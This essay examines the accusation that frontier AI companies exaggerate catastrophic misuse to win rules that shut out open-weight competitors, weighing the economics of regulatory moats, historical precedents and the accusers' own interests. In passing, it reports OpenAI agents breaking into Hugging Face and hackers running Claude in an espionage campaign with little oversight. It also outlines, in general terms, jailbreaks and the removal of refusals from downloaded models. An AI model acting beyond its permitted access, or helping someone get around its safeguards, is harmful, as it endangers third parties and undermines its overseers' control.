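# The regulatory-moat critique of warnings about catastrophic AI misuse

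## What is a regulatory moat, and when does a safety rule create one?

The regulatory-moat critique is the accusation that the companies building the most capable AI systems stress AI-assisted weapons and other catastrophes to frighten governments into writing rules that shut out competitors. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, along with several technology investors, have made this argument since 2023. The competitors they chiefly have in mind are developers who give their models away for anyone to download.

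In business, a moat is whatever keeps rivals from taking a firm's customers, such as a patent or a factory that nobody else can afford. A regulatory moat is an advantage that a firm gains over its rivals because a rule costs them more than it costs the firm. A rule can create a moat even if the firm never asked for it and the rule is a good one. For example, a hygiene code that closes dirty kitchens may well favour restaurant chains with their own inspectors, but it can still prevent a good deal of food poisoning.

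Regulatory capture is a stronger charge than a regulatory moat. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, which drew on interviews with 17 AI policy experts in early 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues set two conditions for capture: a policy outcome goes against the public interest, and industry influence produced it. A moat can exist without either. They also note that in debates about AI, "regulatory capture" mostly refers to established firms backing strict rules, such as licensing, to keep newcomers out. Their own definition also covers companies lobbying for weak rules, which was the greater worry for most of the experts they interviewed.

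### Closed models, open weights and the weapons question

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer sets by training on enormous quantities of text and other data. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model.

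Some developers keep the file containing a model's weights on their own servers and answer customers' requests over the internet. These models are called closed. Other developers publish the file, as Meta did with its Llama models and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its own. These models are called open-weight, and anyone can download, run and modify them. Any cloud company can host an open-weight model and sell access for little more than the price of the computing, and a customer who runs a decent model in-house has less reason to pay a closed developer. A published model therefore pushes down prices across the market, even if the publisher earns nothing from it.

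The warnings concern catastrophic misuse, in which people use an AI system to cause mass harm, chiefly with biological or chemical weapons or large cyberattacks. The risk depends on uplift, which is how much the system increases a person's ability to cause harm. Developers try to prevent such misuse with safeguards. For example, they train a model to refuse requests for help making a nerve agent, and they run filters that scan requests and answers. Users look for ways around these safeguards, and an input that succeeds is called a jailbreak. It can be as simple as presenting the request as a scene from a novel.

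After a jailbreak, a closed developer can see the traffic, repair the filter, close the account, and in the worst case withdraw the model from everyone. A developer that has released its weights can do none of this for copies people have already downloaded, even if someone discovers a month later that the model is dangerous. Users can delete the filters, which run on their own machines, and can retrain the model on a modest set of examples until it stops refusing.

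Weapons risk affects competition between open and closed developers in a way that most complaints about AI do not. If a model writes biased job advertisements, its developer can improve the next version. But a government that believes a single user could cause thousands of deaths with a model's help will want somebody to be able to refuse requests, monitor use and withdraw access, and only closed developers can do that. The case for restricting open weights also depends on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools such as search engines already make possible. If a user could find the same help with a few searches, publishing the weights adds little danger, so a closed developer's control does little to improve safety.

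### Four claims inside one accusation

People who make the accusation tend to treat four claims as one. The claims need different kinds of evidence, so it helps to assess them separately.

- The danger is exaggerated. This is a claim about biology, chemistry and computer security. Evidence for or against it comes from tests: whether people with a model get further towards a weapon than people with a search engine, or whether a model can break into a defended network.
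- The people who warn of the danger act from commercial motive. Here the useful evidence is what a company does when its warnings are expensive to itself, what its internal documents contain, and whether people with nothing to sell give the same warning.
- The rules they seek would hurt their rivals. Nobody has to read minds for this one. It takes the text of the proposal and some knowledge of what the rivals could afford or would be able to do.
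- They have obtained such rules. The evidence is in the statute books, including who falls under each law and who escapes it.

None of the four claims follows from another. A company can want a moat and be right about the danger. A rule can cripple a rival even if everyone who campaigned for it was sincere, and a cynical campaign can fail. The accusers' motives can also be questioned. Wei and colleagues doubted that some accusations of regulatory capture were sincere, because the companies making them stood to gain from lighter rules.

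### Why a company might want regulation

Companies often resist regulation, but the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". States can offer industries something no company can, the power to coerce. An industry with political influence could ask for money instead, but money attracts newcomers who then claim a share of it. Stigler's example was the American quota on oil imports, which raised the cost of petroleum products by $5 billion a year or more. A much smaller cash subsidy would have satisfied the refiners just as well if they had not had to share it with every new refinery. Limits on who may enter or how much they may sell avoid this problem. Stigler therefore hypothesized that every industry with enough political power will seek to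 control entry. He pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then licensed American airlines and had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

Stigler's study of trucks is closer to the AI dispute, because it concerns one technology threatening another. By the early 1930s trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways, and every state regulated their size and weight. These limits had a legitimate public purpose, since heavy trucks damage roads. But Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, where it competed with the train, and allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Stigler compared limits across the states and found that they were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railway hauls were long (so that trucks threatened the railways less), and where the roads were good. These variables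 explained about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks, for which the effect of road quality was statistically weak. The pattern fits a mixture of railway interest, farm interest and concern for the highways, and does not show that the railways simply dictated the limits.

Economists have since narrowed the theory. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though the two are often associated. A retrospective essay on ProMarket faulted Stigler for overclaiming in his most famous line. Sam Peltzman, an economist in the same tradition, prefers a weaker version, that a rule can do good on balance and still hold back competition (summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). Large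 drug companies can afford to prove a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 made banks safer, but the administrative costs led many smaller banks to leave the business.

Stigler also gave a reason to expect regulation to favor small firms in some cases, though people who cite him against AI rules rarely mention it. Political influence depends on the number of firms as well as their money, so small firms get more from a legislature than their market share would suggest. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily oil use, while the largest could import only 3.8 percent. A law that exempts small AI companies would fit Stigler's article about as well as a law that severely disadvantages them.

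*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) extends the older argument to AI. Dickinson argues that statutes aimed at a particular new technology tend to entrench incumbents, because a few large companies gain a lot from shaping them while everyone else loses only a little each. He would mostly leave AI to the general law of fraud, contract and injury. His evidence is a historical pattern, from the printing press to video games. That is a reason to be suspicious of any new AI statute, but it doesn't measure what a particular statute does. Leaving AI to the courts would not remove the problem either, because lawsuits are expensive and a company with a large legal department survives them better than a start-up does.

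*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) gives a lasting explanation of how a self-interested rule can win public support. Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, had gone to Washington in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He found that industry representatives were sometimes afraid he would succeed in getting rid of a costly rule. He compares this to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, which gives politicians a reason they can state in public. Bootleggers also like the laws, because they shut down legal competition for the day.

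In the AI version of the bootleggers-and-Baptists analogy, frontier developers are the bootleggers, and the researchers and campaigners who fear catastrophe are the Baptists. The analogy explains how people with a commercial interest and people with a moral cause can support the same bill without conspiring, but it doesn't show whether alcohol is harmful or whether Sunday closing reduces the harm. It also fits the AI case a little awkwardly, because the accused companies issue the warnings themselves and so play both parts.

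### How a rule can raise a rival's costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a costly rule leaves a firm better off, which neither Stigler nor Yandle specified. Writing about antitrust law, they argued that a dominant firm does better to raise its rivals' costs than to cut its prices until they go bust. Price-cutting loses the dominant firm money now in return for uncertain gains later. Raising rivals' costs is profitable at once, whether or not they leave the market, because rivals with higher costs sell less and the dominant firm can raise its price or its share. Government regulation is one way to raise those costs. They observed that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

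Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. The dominant firm sells whatever part of market demand the fringe does not supply. If p is the price, x the dominant firm's output and a the strength of the cost-raising measure, the firm chooses a and x to maximise its profit, p·x − C(x, a). Here C is the firm's own cost, and x must equal total demand D(p) minus the fringe's supply S(p, a). The measure makes the fringe supply less at any given price, so the price rises. The measure is profitable if, at the dominant firm's old output, it raises the price by more than it raises the firm's average cost.

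Suppose a rule raises small firms' costs by $1 a unit, which pushes the market price up by 60 cents, and raises the dominant firm's costs by 5 cents a unit. The dominant firm then earns 55 cents more on each unit it sells. How far the price rises depends on the customers. If they would stop buying rather than pay more, the price cannot rise, and the rule only adds to the dominant firm's costs. If they have no alternative, most of the $1 is added to the price.

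The economic model works through costs that rise with every unit sold, and as Hviid and Olczak remarked in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, so did most of the theory that followed. But much of what a safety rule demands of an AI developer is a fixed cost, such as staff to write a safety plan, a round of tests before release, or an outside audit. The developer pays for these once a year or once per AI model, however many questions the model answers. Such a cost gives no rival a reason to charge more per question. It can still help the dominant firm, as Salop and Scheffman briefly mention, because if average costs rise enough, some small firms leave and others never enter. Anyone who claims that a mostly fixed cost creates a moat therefore has to show that the cost is big enough to drive a firm out or keep one from entering.

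### The conditions for a moat, with numbers

An ordinary compliance burden works as a moat only if its cost is largely fixed, the rival falls under the rule, and the rival is less able than the incumbent to comply. If the cost grows in step with revenue, as a percentage levy does, every firm carries the same proportion. If the rival is exempt, only the incumbent pays, and the rule gives the rival an advantage. If rivals can comply as easily as the incumbent, everyone's expenses rise together, which may annoy customers but doesn't change any firm's competitive position.

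In a hypothetical example, a safety law costs each covered developer $10 million a year, whatever its size. That is 0.02 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, but 10 percent for a company with $100 million, which may well decide whether the smaller company survives or has to sell. If the legislature then adds a coverage threshold, a level below which the rule does not apply, of $500 million in yearly revenue, the smaller company is exempt.

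| Yearly revenue | Cost if the rule covers everyone | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.02% of revenue | 0.02% |
| $5 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $100 million | 10% | nothing |

The threshold spares the small company the entire compliance cost. It does nothing for the company with $600 million in revenue, which may be the likelier challenger and still spends 1.7 percent of its revenue on compliance, more than eighty times the leader's share. A firm that grows from $499 million to $501 million also takes on the whole $10 million at once. The threshold therefore narrows the moat and moves it from start-ups to mid-sized companies. Even so, the 1.7 percent may not keep anyone out. A company that means to compete at the frontier already has to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on computing, which is a much larger barrier than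 a $10 million compliance bill.

The example makes two questionable assumptions. The first is that compliance costs every company the same amount. A company with a single model may have much less to test and report than a company with twenty products, and if it can comply for $1 million, its burden at $100 million in revenue falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. The second is that revenue is the right measure for the threshold. A revenue threshold would exempt a young company that has hardly any customers but has raised enough money for one very large training run, while a threshold based on computing power would cover it.

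### Rules that no open-weight developer can meet

Thresholds and exemptions deal with the expense of complying, but some developers cannot meet certain duties at any price. The clearest case is a duty to recall a dangerous model. A closed developer could comply in an afternoon by switching the service off, and would lose only the sales. An open-weight developer can delete its own download page, but copies remain on machines around the world, and it has no record of who holds them and no way to disable them. This is as true of a trillion-dollar company as of a university laboratory. Open-weight developers have similar trouble with a duty to monitor every user, to cut off a user who asks about pathogens, or to guarantee that nobody removes the safeguards.

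A recall duty without exceptions can create a moat through coverage and inability alone, without meeting the fixed-cost condition. It amounts to a ban on releasing weights, because a developer can't recall them once they are public. A duty to test a model for weapons knowledge before release may well cost an open-weight developer more than a closed one, because the open-weight developer ought to test what strangers could turn the model into as well as the model itself. But it can still run the tests, publish the results and release the model.

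The wording of a recall duty can determine whether it ruins open-weight developers or barely affects them. If the duty covers only copies the developer still controls, an open-weight developer meets it with no effort, but the rule doesn't reach the copies that worried people. A duty covering every copy would ruin a company that publishes its weights because the company can't recall them, and that same inability is the safety objection to open weights. Showing that a recall duty hurts open-weight developers is therefore weak evidence that the danger was a pretext. It helps more to ask whether a narrower rule would have dealt with the same danger, such as one that restricts the release only of models that fail a weapons test.

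### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

The precedent that best fits the accusation is US cigarette regulation. In June 2009 President Obama signed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco products. Anti-smoking groups had wanted this for years, and so had Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, which lobbied for the bill.

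A few weeks before the law passed, Higgins (2009), in *Regulating Tobacco May Benefit Cigarette Giant Philip Morris*, reported that Philip Morris held about 51 percent of the American market and its nearest competitor, Reynolds American, about 28 percent. The bill would restrict advertising and require FDA approval for new products. Reynolds lobbied against it because, its spokeswoman said, existing trends tend to continue when companies find it harder to reach customers. Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris, denied that any one firm would gain. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which backed the bill, conceded that it might strengthen Philip Morris but thought this mattered less than shrinking the whole market.

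Critics of the industry agreed about the advantage. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) argued in *Compromise or Capitulation?* that even a perfect law for public health would benefit Philip Morris, the market leader, because such a law tends to preserve the status quo. The actual law further favored established brands over later competitors by exempting products already on sale in February 2007 from the approval that new products needed.

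The company wanted more than to hold back rivals, though. Glantz and colleagues concluded from internal documents that it also hoped to repair its reputation and to shift some of the responsibility for warning smokers, along with some legal liability, onto the government. UCSF's *Study Shows Philip Morris Pursued Tobacco Regulation to Enhance Its Image* (2005) reported that in the company's own market research, 63 percent of the public felt that FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe.

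The Philip Morris precedent shows that a market leader will lobby hard for a safety law that its rivals expect to hurt them, and that it may get one. It doesn't show what happened to market shares afterwards, because Higgins wrote before the vote and Glantz and colleagues within weeks of it. They recorded only expectations, though these came from people on several sides. Investors later reasoned the same way. When regulators threatened to pull e-cigarettes from the shelves over teenage use, Altria's shares rose nearly 7 percent in a day, according to a news report quoted on Econlib, because e-cigarettes had been taking sales from the big tobacco companies. Philip Morris lobbied for the law with a commercial motive, and its rivals had good grounds to complain, but none of this gave anyone a reason to doubt that smoking kills.

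### Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, is the better example for measured effects. Authorities began to enforce it on 25 May 2018. The law made handling personal data harder and legally riskier, but it doesn't favour big companies by name.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked which outside technology vendors more than 27,000 of the most visited websites used for tasks such as placing advertisements or measuring visits. In the week after enforcement of the GDPR began, websites cut their use of these vendors by 15 percent for visitors in the EU, and were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020) estimated that this raised the relative concentration of the vendor market by 17 percent, mostly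 among vendors that use personal data.

In slides on the study, Johnson and colleagues suggested two mechanisms. The first is the fixed-cost explanation, that larger firms have more resources for compliance. The second is that websites may prefer larger vendors because they have better products. In that case, a website that has to cut vendors to comply with a law will drop the small ones first, even if they could all have afforded to comply. A hospital or bank choosing an AI supplier under a new safety law might do the same, and exempting small developers from the law would not prevent it.

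The effect did not last everywhere. By the end of 2018, vendor use and overall concentration had returned to roughly their earlier levels, according to AdExchanger's *Privacy Regs Like GDPR Hurt Competition In The Short Term, Study Finds*, but the change persisted among advertising vendors, the group under the closest regulatory scrutiny.

The best-known figures on exit come from the market for phone apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It attributed the exit of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR, and found that the entry of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. A moat from fixed costs should produce this pattern, in which small producers leave and fewer arrive. It required no lobbying by an incumbent, only a rule that burdened small producers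 more than large ones. The comparison with AI is loose, though. An app may be the work of one person with almost no revenue, who might give up over a few hours of legal paperwork, whereas a company able to train a frontier model already has lawyers.

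## Who has made the accusation, and what exactly did they allege?

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a short statement that compared the risks of AI with those of nuclear war and pandemics. Within weeks, investors and scientists began to argue that these companies had a commercial reason to frighten people. The accusers disagree about which danger the companies exaggerate, whether the executives believe their own warnings, and how much the companies' lobbying has achieved.

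### The investors of 2023

In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI. He accepted that the Baptists are sincere. He identified the bootleggers as chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI vendors, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. He also included among the bootleggers critics who are paid a salary or grant to raise the alarm.

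Andreessen dismissed the idea that AI would decide to kill people, but he accepted that it would make it easier for bad people to do bad things. He argued that hacking and making bioweapons are already crimes, and that governments should enforce those laws and use AI for defence. This approach works better for bank fraud than for a pandemic, because prosecuting someone afterwards does little for the people who died.

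Bill Gurley, a longtime partner at the venture firm Benchmark, gave a talk on regulatory capture at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, in September 2023. He built it on Stigler's line that industries acquire their own regulation, and took his main examples from older industries such as telecoms and medical records. Those examples are a good reason to scrutinize any market leader that welcomes a rule, but they don't show what a particular AI company wants.

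Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, made a narrower case to a US Senate forum on 6 December 2023. In the *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) he predicted that calls for restraint and licensing would lead to rules that "incumbent behemoths will exploit", but he did not say that the people making those calls were insincere. He also complained that people predicting doom offered little or no data. Safety advocates often point out that nobody can fully explain why an AI model gives the answers it does. Casado told the senators that recent advances had "solved this problem", but researchers have still not solved it.

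### Andrew Ng

Ng co-founded Google Brain, a deep-learning research team, and taught OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at Stanford. At the end of October 2023, he told the Australian Financial Review that some large tech companies would rather not compete with open source and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", Business Insider reported. He said lobbyists had used that fear as a weapon. The policy he had in mind was licensing, which SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) quoted him as calling "massively, colossally dumb". Ng named no company, but Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) described the remark as an apparent attack on Altman and on Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

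Elon Musk replied that the risk came from supercomputer clusters costing billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage". A rule limited to such clusters would exempt most start-ups. It could still cover Meta, then the best-known publisher of open weights, so it would only partly answer Ng's objection.

Ng set out the accusation more fully that December in the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* to the Senate's AI forum. He granted that some people who spread these fears are sincere, then listed incentives for hype. He said large companies want licensing or heavy reporting rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them, non-profits need frightening stories to raise funds, and individuals gain visibility and speaking fees.

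Ng also argued in the statement that the danger is small. He multiplied three guesses: a 0.1 percent chance that a leading AI system goes rogue with a goal that involves wiping out humanity, a 1 percent chance that other leading systems fail to stop it, and a 1 percent chance that it gains the means. This gives 1 in 10 million over a century. He called the exercise hypothetical and his assumptions debatable. The second guess is especially open to challenge, because if one company's training methods produce a rogue system, similar methods at other companies may well do the same at the same time.

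That calculation concerns AI acting on its own. Ng wrote separately about people using AI as a weapon, which few of the other accusers have discussed at length. He observed that a chatbot can tell you to find a good coach and train hard, but winning an Olympic medal remains difficult, and a would-be bioterrorist with good advice likewise still has to do the laboratory work. He reported that most of the biologists he had consulted seemed to agree. He also expected an early warning, since drug companies should be able to produce numerous cures cheaply before a poorly funded terrorist could produce a weapon. But the weapon could still come first, because a cure has to be safe and work in patients, while a copy of a known pathogen does not. Ng did not estimate the bioweapon risk numerically and asked the government to fund a detailed study instead.

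He argued that making software flaws easier to find favours defenders over cyberattackers, because defenders can then repair the flaws. He made an exception for unequal opponents, such as a hostile state attacking a regional bank.

Ng has changed his position on cyberattacks since then. Anthropic's Mythos, a 2026 model that was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities in code, led to a White House executive order on frontier models. In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, Ng (2026) called the order a reasonable compromise and wrote that "this time round, there is actually a legitimate risk". He worried that a real danger would be more useful to lobbyists than science fiction had been.

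Ng has kept to his position on extinction. On 17 September 2026, nine days after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", Ng told Bloomberg TV that such fears were "much more science fiction than science". According to NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*, he said a wave of PR had started again, "for probably similar purposes" to the earlier one, meaning publicity and influence over regulation. Coxon is an odd example of corporate PR, since he was attacking his former employers. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, noted that The Next Web's reporting had found people imitating Coxon's post, which reached 150 million views, but had not found coordination.

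At a conference in New Delhi in October 2026, Ng named three business motives for talk of an AI apocalypse: publicity, fundraising (a technology that could end the world must be powerful, so investors pay attention) and regulatory capture (NDTV Profit, 2026). He said a company that has spent billions on training finds it "really annoying" when somebody else publishes a free model. He also warned that businesses have an incentive to blame their mistakes on a rogue AI. This is a separate charge from the regulatory-moat critique, because a company could use that excuse to escape liability without wanting any new rule.

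### Yann LeCun

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and was Meta's chief AI scientist when he joined the dispute at the end of October 2023. Unlike Ng, he named people, writing on X that Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were "doing massive corporate lobbying" and "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". Tangermann quoted the post in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*.

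LeCun's larger worry was the effect of successful lobbying. If governments restricted open-source AI, he argued, a handful of companies from the United States and China would control the systems through which people get their information, harming democracy and cultural diversity. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* reported that he also blamed Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell for giving the lobbyists ammunition, a separate complaint from greed.

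LeCun's next major charge concerned cyberattacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude model to run an espionage campaign with almost no human oversight, and the US senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun answered that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to stoke fear and obtain rules that would shut out open models. But the hackers had used a closed model, so Anthropic's report was, on its face, as much an argument for regulating Anthropic as for regulating anyone else. It supports the case against open weights only indirectly, as an example of the control that a closed developer keeps.

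LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025, repeated the charge at the VivaTech fair in Paris in June 2026. Xataka's *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA* quoted him as saying that Anthropic and a few others are a lobby that opposes open-source AI "because they believe" the technology is intrinsically dangerous. He argued that today's language models only spread knowledge that people already have, and that blocking them is medieval obscurantism. If he is right, the models add little risk. But his argument is stronger for biology than for hacking, since he accepted in the same conversation that these models are very good at mathematics and code.

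The US government had just suspended foreign users' access to Anthropic's most advanced models. Adnkronos' *Yann LeCun* reported that LeCun condemned the suspension and also objected to Anthropic's own decision to reserve its cybersecurity systems for a few large companies. Anthropic's decision raises a fair question about who gets access to powerful tools, but it creates no regulatory moat, because no rule is involved.

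LeCun has wavered on whether Amodei believes what he says. In an October 2026 interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he called Amodei "completely deluded" and "crazy". He said that people in AI safety usually have an agenda, and he said he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with the dangers of AI. That agenda is ideological, and Amodei denies being an adherent. LeCun also called talk of AI killing everyone "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", whereas Ng described it in New Delhi as great PR. They can both be right about its commercial value only if it affects different audiences differently, perhaps by alarming the public and impressing investors.

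By November LeCun had returned to the cynical explanation. *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) quoted a post in which LeCun wrote that Amodei had always hyped the dangers so that governments would outlaw open models and "he would stay in control". Amodei has denied advocating such a ban. Both explanations could be true, because someone who sincerely thinks AI is dangerous may also sincerely think he is the right person to control it. But in that case his warnings are not a pretext, and the dispute is about whether his judgement is sound.

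### David Sacks and Steve Eisman

In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted by The Decoder. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, about Clark's own fear of the technology. Sacks also said the company was chiefly responsible for a rush of state AI regulation that was damaging start-ups. His accusation went further than Ng's and LeCun's because he alleged harm that had already happened.

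Clark said he found the attack perplexing. Amodei replied in a public statement that Anthropic had backed SB 53, a California transparency law that exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because so many of them are its customers. The exemption is a good answer on small firms. The point about customers is weaker, since start-ups that build products on Claude are not the ones competing with it. Neither point addresses larger companies that publish their model weights.

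Steve Eisman, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, made the most cynical version of the accusation on CNBC in September 2026. He said AI companies "realize that there are no moats around their business" and were trying to "manufacture a crisis that will create regulation", according to Asianet Newsable. In a longer quotation in a Substack note by Markus, he said that open-weight models were taking a big share of the market, and that the companies thought they could manipulate the resulting rules to get "the duopoly that they want".

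Eisman's economic argument is plausible, but it only identifies a motive for inventing a crisis, and he offered no evidence that anyone did so. He called the danger "garbage" without discussing weapons or hacking.

### Extinction, hacking and germs

The table sets each accuser's statements against the four claims.

| Accuser | Danger discussed | Exaggerated? | Commercial motive? | Would hurt rivals? | Rules already obtained? |
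|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, 2023 | Extinction, criminal misuse | Extinction yes, misuse no | For some warners | Yes | No |
| Ng, 2023 | Extinction, bioweapons, cyberattacks | Yes | For some warners | Yes | No |
| LeCun, 2023 | Doomsday scenarios | Yes | For the executives | Yes | No, only attempted |
| Casado, 2023 | Extinction | Yes | Not alleged | Yes | No |
| Sacks, 2025 | Fear of AI in general | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, in the states |
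| LeCun, 2025 | Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ng, 2026 | Extinction, cyberattacks | Extinction yes, cyberattacks no | Yes | Yes | No, mostly beaten back |
| Eisman, 2026 | "Terminator" scenarios | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of these statements are about extinction, usually caused by AI that escapes human control. Somebody could agree with all of them and still worry that an open-weight model could teach a graduate student who wants to kill people how to grow a pathogen. That worry depends on whether the model gives such a person real uplift, and apart from Ng's Olympic comparison, the accusers have said little about whether it does.

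The fourth claim is largely missing, and Ng has argued against it. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), he wrote that campaigners had pushed the extinction argument a couple of years earlier and "fortunately our community beat it back". If so, the strategy he attributes to the big companies had mostly failed by then, though he says they are still trying.

Ng has also described a non-commercial motive for restricting open models. In *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023) he wrote of a faction in the United States that wanted to slow the release of open-source AI to keep it from the country's adversaries. He thought the drawbacks too great, but he did not accuse the faction of protecting anyone's profits. A restriction on open weights could therefore pass with support from officials who care only about China, and a closed developer would still gain from it.

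### What the accusers stood to gain

The question of whether Amodei's warnings serve his company also applies to his accusers' claims and their own employers. When LeCun made his accusation in 2023, Meta was giving away its Llama models. The Decoder suggested that Meta might want Llama to become for AI what Android is for phones, a free foundation on which the company could sell other services. Licensing rules or restrictions on open weights would have threatened that plan. The Decoder also argued that LeCun was eminent enough to choose his employer and may have started the open-source strategy himself, in which case his job followed from his opinions.

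LeCun's opinions did not change when he left Meta, which is a partial test of whether they depended on the company's interests. He now chairs AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion at a $3.5 billion valuation, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). Its investors include Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and Eric Schmidt. The company is developing an alternative to language models and is committed to open source, as TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reported. LeCun therefore still benefits from light rules on open models, and he now also benefits if investors decide that language models are less powerful than their makers claim.

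Andreessen sat on Meta's board when he wrote his essay. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had reportedly bought shares in OpenAI that spring, and in December 2023, the same month as Casado's Senate statement, it led a funding round for Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models. The firm therefore had investments on both sides of the dispute, but a fund that makes its money from young companies will generally prefer that nobody need a licence to start one. Sacks was also a venture capitalist and had co-founded Craft Ventures.

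Ng's business interests only partly align with his position. He runs DeepLearning.AI, which teaches people to build with AI, and AI Fund, which invests in start-ups. Both benefit from cheap open models. *Keep Open Source Free!* ends by recommending a course that DeepLearning.AI had made with one of AI Fund's companies, a connection he disclosed. But Ng also wants governments to regulate applications, such as medical devices and lending software, rather than the underlying models, which would place the rules on the kind of company that his courses train people to start. To limit the burden, he proposed that requirements grow with the number of users, so that a start-up with 100 users would have little to do. In 2024 he also joined the board of Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, which gives him a stake in the success of a company he criticises.

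Eisman seems to have had the least at stake. In July 2026 he said he had sold his shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, and was holding cash, according to Asianet Newsable's *'The Big Short' Investor Steve Eisman Warns Markets Will Go 'Straight Down'*. He already doubted then that frontier developers had moats. The Information's *Why Wall Street’s Big, Bad Bears Aren’t Ready to Bet Against AI* described him as one of the more prominent critics of the AI boom. He therefore has a reputation to protect, but that is a small interest compared with a billion-dollar start-up.

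Neither the accusers' interests nor Anthropic's prove them wrong. The accusers' concessions are more informative. After Mythos, Ng accepted the cyber risk, which went against three years of his own argument and brought him no obvious benefit. None of the accusers' statements rests on internal company documents like those that exposed Philip Morris's reasons for wanting FDA regulation. They infer motive from incentive, which Ng has admitted is a weak method. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a 2024 letter in The Batch, he listed the incentives for alarm, then wrote that any specific person's motivations "are hard to guess" and that he would rather argue about policies on their merits.

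### Sincere and worried about business

A milder version of the accusation allows for mixed motives. Max von Thun, Europe director of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware in 2026 that many of the industry's views on safety are "very genuinely held", but he thought commercial considerations mattered as well (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). OpenAI and Anthropic are spending huge sums and seeking money from the stock market while cheaper models catch up with them, and he said "they don't have huge moats" despite their many users.

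Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI governance at King's College London, found the timing "very suspicious" because American companies were calling for slower frontier development just as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting them on price. She believes the companies have "some safety concerns" and "some commercial anxiety". She also complained that influential Americans portray open models as inherently less secure, although OpenAI's closed systems had caused serious incidents.

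The timing of the warnings is some evidence of a commercial motive, but cheap Chinese models arrived in the same period that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An honest safety team would have issued stronger warnings at about the same time. Von Thun and Loke can accept this because their version of the accusation requires only a mixed motive and the possibility of rules that harm rivals. It would still hold if the weapons risk were found to be real, whereas Eisman's would not.

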